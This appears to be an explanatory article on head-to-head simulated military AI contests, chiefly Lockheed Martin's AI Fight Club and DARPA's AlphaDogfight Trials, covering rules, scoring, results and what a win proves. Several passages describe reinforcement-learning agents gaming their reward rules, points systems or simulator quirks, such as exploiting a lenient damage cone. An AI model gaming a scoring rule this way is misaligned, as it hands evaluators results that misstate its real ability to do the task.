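# Head-to-head AI competitions in simulated military scenarios: what they measure and what they leave out

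## What these contests are, and how AI Fight Club works

In a head-to-head military AI competition, AI systems from different teams fight each other in a computer simulation of combat and are scored to determine the winner. The teams prepare their software and connect it to the simulator beforehand, and nobody steers the forces once a match has begun. The best-documented example is the AlphaDogfight Trials, a tournament of simulated dogfights that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held in 2019 and 2020. The most ambitious current one is AI Fight Club, which the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin announced in June 2025 with plans for battles on land, at sea, in the air and in space.

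Many companies now offer AI for military use, but buyers have trouble telling which products work, and trials with real aircraft or ships are slow and expensive. John Clark, Lockheed Martin's senior vice president of technology and strategic innovation, presented AI Fight Club at a Washington conference as a partial remedy. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he wanted a venue to prove that AI products work as advertised in the glossy brochures at the same conference. How much a win in a simulator can prove depends on how the organisers design the contest.

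### The parts of a contest

Each contest has five parts, and a change to any one of them can change who wins.

The agent is the AI system that a team enters. It receives the state of the simulated battle, or as much of it as its side could plausibly see, and issues commands such as turning, climbing, firing or sending boats to a location. The simulation is the program that takes both sides' commands, calculates what happens over the next moment, including movement, detection and hits, and sends the new state back to the agents. This repeats until the match ends. The scenario is the fixed description of the fight that the organisers load into the simulation. It sets out the forces, their starting positions, what each side can see, the objectives and the time limit.

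The score is a number that summarizes how a match went. Military analysts often use a measure of effectiveness, which is meant to express how far a side achieved its military objective. For a defender, this could be the share of landing craft it stopped.

The last part is the tournament format. In a round robin, every team plays every other team. In a bracket, the loser of each match drops out until one team is left. With eight teams, a round robin takes 28 matches and a bracket takes seven. The bracket is cheaper to run and more entertaining to watch, but it leaves 21 pairings unplayed, and a strong team that meets the eventual champion in the first round finishes with the same record as the weakest team.

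An agent can be a set of hand-written rules ("if an enemy is behind you, break left"), a search program that looks a few moves ahead, or a neural network. Designers usually train such networks by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. They first write a reward rule, which for a dogfight might give 1 point for every second behind the enemy aircraft and 100 for a hit, and take away 1,000 for flying into the ground. The untrained agent issues more or less random commands. After each batch of simulated fights, the training algorithm adjusts the agent's internal parameters so that commands that tended to precede high rewards become more likely and others less likely. Formally, the algorithm tries to maximise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁, r₂, … are the rewards at successive moments and γ is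 a number slightly below 1, which makes a reward now count for more than the same reward later.

An agent trained like this becomes good at whatever the rule rewards, which may differ from what the designers intended. If the penalty for crashing is too heavy, for instance, the agent may learn to stay high and avoid the fight. Training also requires an enormous number of fights, so it takes place in simulators. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit*, an account of a project with the US Air Force Test Pilot School, describes agent training that took hours and covered billions of simulated missions.

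An agent in training also needs an opponent. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the agent, either the current version or one saved earlier in training. The opponent therefore improves along with the agent, and the team doesn't need a library of expert opponents. But the agent only faces styles of fighting that its own training produces.

### How they differ from other tests

In a human wargame, the players act as commanders and decide what their forces do, and umpires or a computer work out the results. The organisers mostly want to learn how people reason about a problem and where a plan fails, and seldom care much about ranking the players.

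A fixed benchmark gives every system the same tasks and scoring key, so one system's result does not depend on who else has entered. The US Army's evaluation of battle-management software for the defence of Guam, in summer 2026, was roughly of this type. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Lockheed Demos AI Battle Manager for Guam Defense*, Lockheed Martin ran its prototype against a simulated island-defence scenario at Fort Bliss, Texas, and said the software met all the demonstration criteria. In a head-to-head contest, a team's score depends on how good its opponents are, so a win over a weak field may mean very little.

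Matches between humans and AI systems look more like AI Fight Club from the outside, and one is run by a programme with a similar name. FIGHT CLUB, an extracurricular wargaming programme at Marine Corps University, is separate from Lockheed Martin's competition. It scheduled a "Mindgame" tournament for 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. Harper (2026) reports in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* that Marines and other participants will play online against an AI adversary from the company Strategy Robot. One of the two scenarios has opposing carrier strike groups, and the other has a drone swarm. The tournament ranks the human players by how well they do against the AI.

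The university also published its scoring rule before play began. MeriTalk's *Marine Corps’ New ‘Fight Club’ Pits Humans Against AI* reports that a player must complete at least five games in each scenario, and that the final score combines the averages of the player's five best games in each. A player who does brilliantly in five games out of fifty will therefore tie with one who plays only five and does equally well in all of them. The ranking will reflect peak performance and persistence, but give little indication of how well a player usually does.

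An operational test is even further away. In one, the intended users try out a complete system in realistic conditions to help decide whether to field it. Flying an AI agent on a real aircraft does not by itself count as an operational test. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live target over eight flights of the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the Test Pilot School uses for experiments. Defense Daily's *USAF F-16 VENOM Aircraft To Enter DARPA’s Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements Program* describes further test flights with other modified F-16s. These aircraft were flown by test organisations to find out whether the technology works, rather than by front-line squadrons to find out whether they could go to war with it.

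### Robustness, reliability and readiness

Publicity for AI contests tends to run three words together that mean different things.

Robustness is an agent's ability to maintain its performance when an opponent or the conditions change in ways the agent was not trained for. A tester checks for it by introducing a change, such as an opponent with unfamiliar tactics, a jammed radar, or a missile with a longer range than any in training.

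Reliability is the probability of acceptable behaviour over repeated use in stated conditions. To estimate it, a tester holds the conditions steady and repeats the run many times. If an agent behaves acceptably in 990 runs out of 1,000, its estimated reliability is 99 per cent in those conditions only. Someone also has to decide what counts as acceptable. No air force would call an agent reliable if it won nearly every fight but occasionally shot at a friendly aircraft.

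An agent can easily have one of these properties without the other. It might beat one familiar opponent 99 times in 100 but lose badly to an unfamiliar one. Another agent might win only 70 per cent of the time, but do so against every opponent and in all conditions, which makes it robust but not very reliable.

Readiness is the judgement that a whole system is good enough to put into service for a stated job. The system includes the agent, the aircraft or ship that carries it, the people who supervise it, the data links, the maintenance and the rules for its use. An agent could be robust and reliable and still not be ready, because nobody has trained the crews or because the software cannot run on the aircraft's computer.

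### What Lockheed Martin announced

Lockheed Martin (2025) announced AI Fight Club on 3 June 2025. The company said it was building a simulator, which it called a "synthetic environment", and invited teams from across industry to enter their AI systems in head-to-head matches. It expected to finish the simulator by the end of September 2025 and hold the first competition in the last quarter of that year.

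The project seems to have started as a platform for Lockheed Martin to test its own algorithms, according to *Lockheed Martin launches "AI Fight Club" for testing algorithms of warfare*, a Ukrainian digest of a report in the trade publication SpaceNews. The company then decided to open it to smaller suppliers that had promising technology but no test facilities up to Pentagon standards. This access benefits small firms whether or not they win. The Washington Times quoted Clark as saying that small companies with good ideas often lack the capital for a full test environment, and that they could now connect to Lockheed Martin's.

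The company named four types of scenario as examples of what the organisers might select. Its public pages give the names and very little else, so the glosses here are only what the terms ordinarily mean:

- Airborne operations in a contested environment: aircraft carry out a mission in airspace where enemy fighters or missiles can attack them.
- Layered homeland defence: sensors and interceptors at several distances try to stop an attack on home territory, and whatever gets past one layer meets the next.
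- Coastal defence against amphibious assault: one side tries to land a force from the sea and the other tries to prevent it.
- Space-based surveillance and reconnaissance: satellites search for objects of interest and keep track of them.

Defense Daily's *Lockheed Martin Unveils All Comers 'Fight Club' To Test Out AI Models* reported that AI Fight Club would start with airborne operations. It listed collaborative combat aircraft (uncrewed aircraft meant to fly alongside crewed fighters) and Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, as possible later subjects.

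Some of the four types suit a head-to-head format better than others. Air combat between equal forces resembles a sport, because both sides have the same aircraft and the same aim. In coastal defence, the attacker and defender have different aims, so a fair match probably requires the teams to play twice and swap sides. In surveillance, the opponent's role is not obvious. Two teams might race to find the same targets, or one might hide while the other searches, and these formats would test different skills. Lockheed Martin has not said which it intends.

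### The rules

The fullest public account of the rules is the competition's web page, Lockheed Martin's *AI Fight Club™*. Companies and academic groups register and form teams, which are supposed to include people with expertise in AI development, military operations and the field in question. Each registered team receives a participant guide that sets out the scenario, scoring, evaluation criteria and interface requirements, meaning the format in which the simulator sends the state of the battle and accepts commands. The teams connect their systems to the arena, and the organisers pair them in a bracket.

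In each match, teams earn points on metrics that the organisers set and share with them before the tournament. Lockheed Martin describes these metrics as informed by operations analysis, which uses mathematical models to compare ways of solving military problems. The winner receives a championship title. Government representatives attend and talk with the competitors, but the page does not mention any role for them in the scoring.

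Fixing the metrics beforehand is good practice because it stops an organiser from later choosing the measure on which a favoured team did best. But a team that knows exactly how the points work can train its agent to collect them, and a high score then reflects skill at the military task only to the extent that the points reward that skill. Outsiders cannot judge how closely the points match the task, because the guide goes to registered teams and the public page does not list the metrics.

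Teams may publish their own results within the terms of the participant guide. Lockheed Martin and the performing teams decide together whether to announce the outcome of an event. The SpaceNews digest reports that the company also promised to protect entrants' intellectual property. Firms with trade secrets would probably not enter otherwise, but confidentiality is in tension with the aim of showing buyers which products work.

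### From late 2025 to May 2026

By January 2026, Lockheed Martin had moved the first event on its *AI Fight Club™* page from the last quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, though the same page also gave the date as "spring 2026". The company gave no reason for the change. It described the first event as virtual air-to-air combat between two teams of four AI-piloted fighters, each aiming to dominate the enemy while taking minimal losses. The aircraft would be fourth-generation fighters, a group of designs from the 1970s and 1980s that includes the F-16.

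Lockheed Martin (2026) reported on 6 May 2026 that this event had taken place at its Center for Innovation in Virginia. Two outside companies took part, Ansys Government Initiatives and ATG. Ansys Government Initiatives is the government-focused arm of Ansys, which makes engineering simulation software. ATG is a small defence contractor that makes autonomy software for aircraft, ground vehicles and boats, and was built around veterans and former engineers from the large arms companies. Lockheed Martin's AI Center also took part, as did Skunk Works, its division known for experimental aircraft. The agents fought a series of four-against-four missions live in front of an audience.

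Lockheed Martin's *AI Fight Club™* (2026), a feature article the company published the same day, adds that the simulator is called Cogniverse and that five different "AI agent teams" fought each other. It does not say who fielded them. Even if the two outside companies and two Lockheed Martin units each entered a team, that makes only four, so either someone entered more than one or the company did not name every participant. At least one of the five was probably Lockheed Martin's own.

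The list of what the company left out is longer than the list of what it told:

- who won, or whether there was a champion at all;
- how many matches the agents fought, and whether the organisers used the bracket from the rules page;
- the scores, the number of aircraft lost, and the metrics behind the points;
- how the agents worked, how their makers trained them, and whether one agent commanded all four aircraft on a side or each aircraft had its own;
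- which weapons and sensors the simulated aircraft carried.

The missing metrics matter because "dominate the enemy" and "take minimal losses" are separate aims, and somebody has to decide how to trade one against the other. Suppose one team shoots down four aircraft and loses three, while another in the same position shoots down two and loses none. The second team wins, two points to one, if the score is kills minus losses, but the first wins if kills come first and losses only break ties. Without knowing the scoring rule, outsiders would have learned little about how the winning team fights, even if the winner had been published.

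Irene Helley, the company's vice president of applied AI, said that the agents had shown exceptional potential in meeting the standards of the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense. This is the organiser's opinion of its own event, and it gave no figures to support it. The large numbers in the release, such as 114 years' worth of simulated tests in a month, describe the scale of the testing, not how well any agent did. Trade coverage has not supplied that information either. Chomsky's *Lockheed Martin launches AI Fight Club to accelerate development* repeats the company's account, attributes it to the company and gives no other source.

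AI Fight Club has held only this one event, according to public reports. No announcement of a second had turned up by early December 2026, seven months later. Lockheed Martin had said in May that future events would include other platforms and several domains, but gave no date. The coastal defence, surveillance and homeland defence scenarios have therefore apparently not been run. (The Guam demonstration at Fort Bliss had a related subject, but it was an Army evaluation unconnected to AI Fight Club.) A private event could have gone unreported, because the rules leave publicity to the organiser and the teams. Still, the coastal defence scenario is publicly known only as a plan, so AI Fight Club can't yet be cited as evidence about AI in coastal defence.

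### An organiser with several roles

Lockheed Martin owns the simulated arena, chooses the scenarios, sets the metrics and has a say in what the public learns. It also develops its own combat agents. The agent in the X-62A intercepts came from Supermassive, a Skunk Works system that generates and trains such agents, and Lockheed Martin mentions a Skunk Works team among those that ran the month of tests inside Cogniverse. The company also sells to the US military, which the results are meant to inform, and is trying to sell it AI such as the Guam software, for which the Army had put out a call to industry.

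None of this shows that the first event was unfair, and the arrangement makes some sense. A company that builds fighters knows a good deal about simulating them, and few others could afford to set up such an arena and invite small firms into it. But an outsider cannot check whether the event was fair. A team that has practised in a simulator for months will know its quirks, such as a radar model that loses targets at a certain angle, and an agent trained there will exploit them even if nobody planned it. Lockheed Martin has not published how long each team had access before the event.

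Outside companies that do well might become suppliers to Lockheed Martin, according to the SpaceNews digest, and Lockheed Martin itself mentions possible partnerships for standout teams. A firm that hopes for a contract with the organiser has little reason to complain in public about the scoring. Much of this worry would go away if Lockheed Martin released the participant guide and the match logs, or let a government laboratory do the scoring. Until then, results from AI Fight Club deserve about the same weight as a manufacturer's own test data.

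### The claims that people draw from a win

In the June 2025 announcement, Clark said that the battles would determine the "most robust, reliable and effective models". Lockheed Martin says on the rules page that winning models will meet exacting Department of War standards, which it does not name, and that this will show they can feasibly be used in future defence work. In the feature on the first event, the company wrote that it could evaluate how each team performed "as they would have in the real world". The May release goes further and refers to "verified, validated solutions" for the armed forces.

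Put in order, these statements form a chain of inferences:

1. The agent won the tournament.
2. Therefore it is stronger than the other entrants, and would usually beat them if they met again.
3. Therefore it is robust, and would also hold up against opponents and conditions it has never met, including an opponent that has studied it for weaknesses.
4. Therefore it is good in reality, where sensors give false readings and aircraft do not behave quite as the simulator has them behave.
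5. Therefore it is reliable, and will behave acceptably almost every time somebody uses it.
6. Therefore it is ready, and a commander can put it into service.

Each "therefore" needs evidence beyond the line above it. The results of a single bracket might weakly support the second line, but they provide almost no evidence about the sixth. The lines also don't depend on each other as neatly as their order suggests. An agent that finished third could be the most reliable, and a buyer might well prefer it to the champion. For AI Fight Club's first event, the public record does not yet support even the first line, because Lockheed Martin has not named a winner.

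## The AlphaDogfight Trials: rules, tournament and results

Outsiders can judge the AlphaDogfight Trials much better than AI Fight Club, because the organisers and one of the finalists published detailed accounts. The contest ran from September 2019 to August 2020, so its agents are a poor guide to what AI can do in air combat today. But readers can still follow how its rules led to certain tactics and those tactics led to the result.

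A dogfight is a close-range fight between aircraft whose pilots can see each other. DARPA organised the trials as a first step towards Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme to automate parts of air combat and build pilots' trust in the automation. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, list three questions that the contest was supposed to answer:

1. Can an AI algorithm learn to fight within visual range?
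2. Can DARPA attract a varied set of companies, including some that are not traditional defence contractors?
3. Can an unusual programme structure, in this case a competition, speed up the development of new AI technology?

DeMay and colleagues answer yes to all three questions. They work at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which ran the event for DARPA. They are clearly right about the companies. Heron Systems, a firm of about 30 people without a long history as a Pentagon supplier, won the tournament, and another newcomer, PhysicsAI, reached the last four. Their claim about speed is weaker. They think an ordinary contract with one delivery at the end would probably have achieved less, but DARPA did not run one for comparison. Whether the agents learned to dogfight depends on how closely the simulated fight resembled a real one.

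### The entrants and the arena

The eight teams were Aurora Flight Sciences (a Boeing company), EpiSys Science, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. The smallest had four people, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). There was no prize money.

APL built the simulated arena, wrote the test opponents and evaluated the entrants, but did not compete for the title. Lockheed Martin was an entrant with no control over the arena or the scoring, whereas it owns both in AI Fight Club. APL still had some interest in calling the trials a success, because it was reporting on its own event.

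The test opponents came in four grades. "Zombie" flew straight and level at a fixed speed, much like a cruise missile. "Rosie" changed height and speed slightly on a timer. "BUD FSM" stood in for a novice pilot by classifying the state of the fight and choosing a scripted response. A scripted agent like this might brake sharply when an enemy closes from behind, to make it overshoot.

"AlphaMav0" was meant to represent an expert. APL trained it by reinforcement learning and self-play, without human examples. The newest version fought earlier versions stored in a library, facing the more skilled ones more often. Whenever it won a large enough share of its fights, the training program added a frozen copy of it to the library. Before the first trial, APL gave the teams its test opponents to train against.

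APL dates the first trial to November 2019, while DARPA dates it to October. The agents struggled just to fly the aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*. By the second trial, in January 2020, the leading agents were making moves that pilots recognised as basic fighter manoeuvres. In both trials the teams fought only opponents supplied by APL. The pandemic then delayed the finals, and APL used the extra time to have the teams fight each other in an online round robin in May.

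### One fight, step by step

The fullest description of the rules comes from Lockheed Martin's team. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat*, describe a fight between two simulated F-16s. An open-source program, JSBSim, calculates how each aircraft responds to its controls, including how it rolls, pitches, turns and loses speed. A fight proceeds like this:

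1. The simulator places both aircraft in the air, each with a "health" of 1.0. The starting positions may favour one side or neither.
2. It sends each agent the state of its own aircraft, such as speed, fuel and thrust, together with the opponent's position, velocity, orientation and health. These numbers are exact, with no simulated sensor error, and they keep coming even when the opponent is directly behind.
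3. Each agent returns settings for the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle, which control roll, pitch, yaw and engine power.
4. The simulator moves both aircraft forward by one fiftieth of a second, subtracts any damage from their health, and returns to step 2.
5. The fight ends when an aircraft's health reaches zero. An aircraft that drops below 1,000 feet loses at once, as if it had hit the ground. If both are still flying after 300 seconds, the fight is a draw.

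A full-length fight therefore has 15,000 rounds of commands. None of these commands fires a gun, because the simulator does not model bullets. Each aircraft has an invisible cone projecting from its nose, 2 degrees wide, and it damages an opponent that is inside the cone and between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At 1,000 feet the cone is about 35 feet across, a little more than the wingspan of an F-16. The opponent loses health at this rate:

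damage per second = (3000 − *d*) / 2500

Here *d* is the distance between the aircraft in feet. The damage is zero when they are closer than 500 feet or farther apart than 3,000 feet. Since health starts at 1.0, dividing 1 by the damage rate gives the number of seconds it takes to destroy an undamaged opponent at a constant distance.

| Distance | Damage per second | Time to destroy |
| --- | --- | --- |
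| 500 ft | 1.0 | 1 second |
| 1,000 ft | 0.8 | 1.25 seconds |
| 2,000 ft | 0.4 | 2.5 seconds |
| 2,900 ft | 0.04 | 25 seconds |

An agent at 1,000 feet thus does damage twice as fast as one at 2,000 feet.

### Why the rules favoured head-on attacks

The formula does not include the direction of the attack, so a hit from the front counts for as much as a hit from behind. Fighter pilots, however, learn to get behind an enemy, where they can shoot and the enemy cannot shoot back. Getting there takes time and skill, whereas in a head-on pass the opponent flies straight into the cone.

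Suppose two aircraft approach each other head-on at a steady speed, and one keeps its nose exactly on the other from 3,000 feet to 500. The damage it inflicts rises evenly from 0 to 1 per second, for an average of 0.5. If the pass lasts two seconds, the total damage is 1.0, which is enough to destroy a fresh opponent. Three quarters of that damage comes in the second half of the pass, so an agent has good reason to hold its course until the last moment.

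Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, told Aviation Week that training rules keep aircraft at least 500 feet apart and forbid gunshots at angles above 135 degrees, which rules out nearly head-on shots. He said that both aircraft in the final match between the AI and a human pilot had routinely broken these limits. The Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020) reports that some of the winning agent's passes came within 100 feet of a collision. It adds that in combat, a pilot who blows up an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage. The published rules contain no penalty for flying into wreckage.

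The cone also made shooting easier than it is with a real gun. A pilot has to decide when to fire and aim ahead of a moving target, because bullets take time to arrive. In the trials, damage began as soon as the opponent was in the cone. Benjamin Bell, who led the development of Heron's agent, said this spared the teams from training an agent to decide when to pull the trigger, a decision on which there is very little data.

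Heron's agent, Falco, suited these rules very well. It turned towards its opponent at once, flew at it nose to nose and veered off at the last moment. Heron trained Falco for about five weeks on at least four billion examples, against a league of 102 agents with different reward rules, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft. This gave Falco a wider range of opponents than copies of itself would have.

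Bell also credited Falco's low command rate. It issued new commands only about ten times a second, while most rivals seemed to use all fifty. In Aviation Today (2020), he explained that this made Falco's flying smoother and forced it to settle on a course that would keep the opponent in the cone. An agent that corrects itself fifty times a second can easily jitter, which makes it hard to keep an opponent inside a cone 35 feet across.

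### How Lockheed Martin's agent worked

Lockheed Martin's agent, PHANG-MAN, had two levels. The lower level contained three trained policies. A policy is a rule, here stored in a neural network, that turns the state of the fight into commands. Each policy could fly a whole fight alone. The three differed mainly in what their designers had rewarded and in their starting positions in training fights.

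The control zone policy tried to get behind the opponent and stay in the region from which the opponent could hardly escape. Its reward function added points for sitting behind the opponent with its nose pointed at it, for closing in during a pursuit and for scoring hits. It subtracted points for taking hits, flying too low and coming so close that it might overshoot. Retired fighter pilots helped with the design.

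The aggressive shooter received a larger reward for hits at short range, as in the contest's damage formula. It learned to attack from the front and the side, which did a lot of damage but left it open to counter-attack. The conservative shooter received the same reward for a hit at any distance within range. It tended to hold a position from which it could keep scoring hits, even if each did little damage.

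At the upper level, a fourth network, the policy selector, chose which of the three policies should fly the aircraft. It chose ten times a second, and the chosen policy issued commands fifty times a second. The team trained the three policies and froze them before training the selector, so that the selector would not have to learn when to use policies that were still changing.

The team trained all four networks with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that maximises the expected sum of *r* + α*H*. Here *r* is the reward at each step, *H* (entropy) measures how widely the agent spreads its choices among the available actions, and α sets the weight of entropy relative to reward. The entropy term encourages the agent to keep trying different manoeuvres instead of settling early on the first one that works.

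Pope and colleagues report that the selector did at least as well against each opponent as the best single policy for that opponent, and significantly better than any one policy across several opponents. It also used a different mix of policies against a copy of itself than against an agent that moved at random. The team used in-house opponents for these comparisons and for those between 13 versions of the whole agent. The comparisons are good evidence that switching between policies helped, but the team could not tell from them how the agent would do against Falco.

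### The three final days

The finals took place online from 18 to 20 August 2020. APL presented them like an e-sports event, with a studio and expert commentators. The recording had drawn more than 440,000 views by the time APL wrote its account.

Host reports in *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials* that each team fought five APL opponents on the first day. The second day was a round robin of 28 pairings, each a best-of-20 match. Starting positions ranged from good to bad for each side, so an agent had to defend as well as attack. The four teams with the highest total scores advanced to a bracket on the third day, where each match had 20 fights, all from neutral starting positions.

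Every agent met every other before any was eliminated, so an unlucky draw mattered less than in a pure knockout bracket. The change of starting positions also mattered, because a neutral start usually leads to a head-on pass, the situation that suited Falco best.

Heron went into the bracket in first place, followed by Lockheed Martin, PhysicsAI and Aurora. In the semi-finals, Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI by 13 kills to 2 and Heron beat Aurora by 17 to 2. The kills do not add up to 20 in either match. The remaining fights may have been draws, or an aircraft may have dropped below the floor without APL crediting the other side with a kill. Crashes continued into the last day, when one of the four finalists had three, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

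Heron won the final by 16 kills to 4. Pope and colleagues report that in most fights their agent, PHANG-MAN, did not survive the first head-on exchange, although Falco often came out of it with very little health left. PHANG-MAN scored 7 per cent more shots, but from farther away, so each did less damage. It tended to break off its attack at about 800 feet to get into a better position for the next pass, while Falco kept coming. Their explanation for the loss fits the damage formula well, since an agent that turns away at 800 feet in the steady head-on pass described above gives up nearly a quarter of the damage it could have done.

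The team suspected that its training had caused this. In practice fights, it had raised each aircraft's health from 1 to 10. Even three seconds of perfect aim in a head-on pass would do only 1.5 points of damage, which is fatal in the contest but only 15 per cent of an aircraft's health in training. The first pass therefore rarely decided a practice fight, and it made sense to give up a few hits for a better position later. The agent's inputs also did not include its opponent's remaining health, so it could not detect when one more second of attack would win the fight.

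Bell gave a different explanation, telling Aviation Week that in many of the head-on exchanges Lockheed's agent kept losing its aim for fractions of a second while Falco held steady. Both explanations may be true. If the team counted every return to the target as a shot, an unsteady aim would help explain why PHANG-MAN had more of them, but Lockheed's paper does not describe how the team counted.

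PHANG-MAN generally gained the upper hand when it survived the first exchange, so it was not simply the worse pilot. Its makers argued that it would make a trustworthy wingman when self-preservation matters most. They had an interest in saying so, but penalizing the winner for damage it took would have narrowed Heron's margin. Heron still deserved its win under APL's rules. The Center for Public Integrity counted 213 kills and 16 losses for Heron's agent against other computers.

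### The matches against human pilots

After the final, Falco fought an Air Force pilot with the call sign "Banger", who had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16. He belonged to the District of Columbia Air National Guard and had recently graduated from the F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*.

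Banger sat in a chair with replica controls and wore a virtual-reality headset, which let him turn his head to follow the other aircraft. The display showed his speed, altitude, angle of attack and distance to the target, along with health bars for both aircraft. An icon pointed towards the opponent whenever it left his field of view, and his view flashed red when he was hit. APL developed the display with current and former pilots, and intended it to give a human the same information the agent received.

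Falco won all five fights in about ten minutes. It won the first four quickly, with accurate shots as the aircraft met. In the fifth, Banger avoided the early head-on attacks by manoeuvring sharply out of the plane of the fight, then took the fight down towards the 1,000-foot floor. This was a sensible plan, because in earlier trials Heron's agents had dropped below the floor in almost half of their defensive fights. But Heron had worked on this weakness before the finals, and Falco stayed above the floor and won. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, a Navy squadron commander counted 15 valid uses of the gun by Falco over the five fights and none by Banger.

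Falco was not the only agent to beat a human. Pope and colleagues report that PHANG-MAN also won 5–0 against an instructor-course graduate, by shooting from the front and side and exploiting his mistakes. They describe it as one of four agents to do so. APL's article describes only Heron's match in detail, but says the "top teams" had shown they could beat expert pilots.

Falco beat PHANG-MAN 16 to 4, yet both beat the human 5–0, so the human matches could not show which agent was stronger. If four separately developed agents all won, some of their advantage probably came from things they shared, such as exact data and a gun that needed no trigger. Each match against the human also had only five fights, which is a very small sample.

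### The objections, and the replies to them

The pilots and organisers raised most of the objections themselves, some during the broadcast. Javorsek said that the results came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers", and that pilots never trust simulation alone (Fortune, 2020).

The agents' most obvious artificial advantage was perfect information. Justin Mock, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons school who commentated on the event, called Falco's aim "superhuman" but pointed out that no pilot in a real fight has perfect data about both aircraft. APL acknowledges this in its article. Banger's headset narrowed the gap by always showing him an arrow to his opponent, but a person reading a display cannot absorb a full set of exact numbers many times a second.

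The lack of physical strain, by contrast, helped Banger. The last fight included a long turn at 9 G. In a real aircraft, he would have weighed nine times as much as usual and had to tense his legs and abdomen to stay conscious. The Navy commander in The War Zone recalled holding 9 G for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge and then going home for a nap. Banger could also adapt between fights, while the rules barred the agents from learning during the event. But fighter pilots don't normally train in virtual reality. GTRI (2020), the institute behind the Georgia Tech entry, suggested that the outcome might have been different if an AI had flown a real aircraft against pilots instead.

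The argument over head-on attacks is harder to settle. Banger said years of training under the safety rules had made him reluctant to fly so close or take such shots, and that the agent exploited this. The agent arguably won by breaking rules that the human had absorbed, but those rules exist for training and would not apply in a war. A collision is also less serious when nobody is on board, and Banger said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take that shot at an enemy.

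Whether the tactic would work outside the simulator depends largely on the gun. The Navy commander estimated that a head-on pass gives a pilot about three seconds to track, assess and shoot while avoiding a collision, and he thought a human would be unlikely to hit. He was impressed that the agent could aim so fast. But the trials replaced the gun with a cone, so they showed that an agent can point an aircraft very precisely but did not test how often real bullets would hit.

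Other critics objected that the contest was too narrow, with one aircraft on each side, no missiles and no decisions about whom to attack. DARPA had chosen dogfighting partly because it was narrow. Tim Grayson, who directed the office in charge, called it a closed-world problem that an algorithm can learn well, and said that machines were still a long way from making more strategic decisions. ACE was supposed to let software handle the manoeuvring while the pilot managed the battle. These aims answer the charge that DARPA misunderstood the result, but the 5–0 score does not show how well software would make the decisions left to the pilot.

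Some DARPA officials sounded more cautious than others. Before the finals had produced any results, acting deputy director David Honey said in his opening speech that the tools were ready for weapons designers to use. During the last day's broadcast, officials said that AI still had a long way to go before pilots would hand over the controls in combat, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020).

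Javorsek noticed some peculiar behaviour in the fights, and Verdict quotes him as warning after the match that the agent might also have been "latching onto some weird digital artefact" that nobody had considered. More fights in the same simulator could not rule this out, because a flaw in the simulator would affect every fight. Testers would need a different simulator or a real aircraft, and DARPA later flew AI agents on a modified F-16.

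## Scores: turning coastal defence, air combat and surveillance into points

The damage formula shaped the result of the AlphaDogfight Trials, even though one aircraft shooting at another is about as simple as a military task gets. Defending a coast or watching an ocean involves several aims at once, so whoever writes the rules also has to decide how to weigh those aims against each other.

### From an order to a number

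To turn an order such as keeping an enemy from taking a stretch of coast into a ranking of AI agents, an organiser goes through four steps and loses some information at each.

1. The organiser picks a measure of effectiveness, such as the share of landing craft stopped. Whatever the measure leaves out no longer affects the result, including what the boats carried, whether the enemy could try again the next day, and whether the defender shelled a fishing village on the way.
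2. The organiser gives each measure a weight and adds them up. Two agents with the same total may have done quite different things to earn it.
3. The organiser averages over matches. An erratic agent that stops every boat in nine matches and lets all 20 ashore in the tenth averages two boats per match. So does a steady agent that lets two ashore every time. If an attacker needs four boatloads of troops to hold the beach, the erratic agent has lost the coast once and the steady one never has.
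4. The organiser compares the averages and names a winner. Anyone who hears only the winner's name does not learn how close the contest was.

Analysts also use measures of performance, such as the share of missiles that hit, which describe how well a component or skill works. An agent can hit with every missile and still lose the coast by shooting at the wrong boats, so these measures are poor substitutes for measuring the outcome, though they are tempting because they are easy to record.

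### Coastal defence

Three measures suit coastal defence. The number of landing craft that get through is closest to the commander's order. The number of defended assets lost covers what the defender is supposed to protect ashore, such as a port or a radar station. The number of interceptors spent matters because a defender can run out. Pathak argues in *Asymmetry Rising* that the central problem for modern warships facing cheap drones is that interceptors are expensive, limited in number aboard each ship, and hard to replace.

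An invented example shows how much scores depend on the weights. A defender with 40 interceptor missiles and some guns guards six sites ashore. Twenty landing craft approach under cover of a swarm of attack drones. Agents A and B each play the defender once against the same attacker, and B uses its guns for much more of the shooting.

| Invented result | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landing craft ashore | 2 | 5 |
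| Sites lost | 1 | 2 |
| Interceptors fired | 37 | 12 |

The organiser charges 10 penalty points for each landing craft that gets ashore, 20 for each site lost and *w* for each interceptor fired. The lower total wins:

penalty = 10 × (craft ashore) + 20 × (sites lost) + *w* × (interceptors fired)

Agent A's penalty is therefore 40 + 37*w*, and agent B's is 90 + 12*w*.

| Penalty per interceptor (*w*) | Agent A | Agent B | Winner |
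| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 77 | 102 | A |
| 2 | 114 | 114 | tie |
| 3 | 151 | 126 | B |

Both agents did exactly the same things in every row. The organiser decided the match by choosing *w*.

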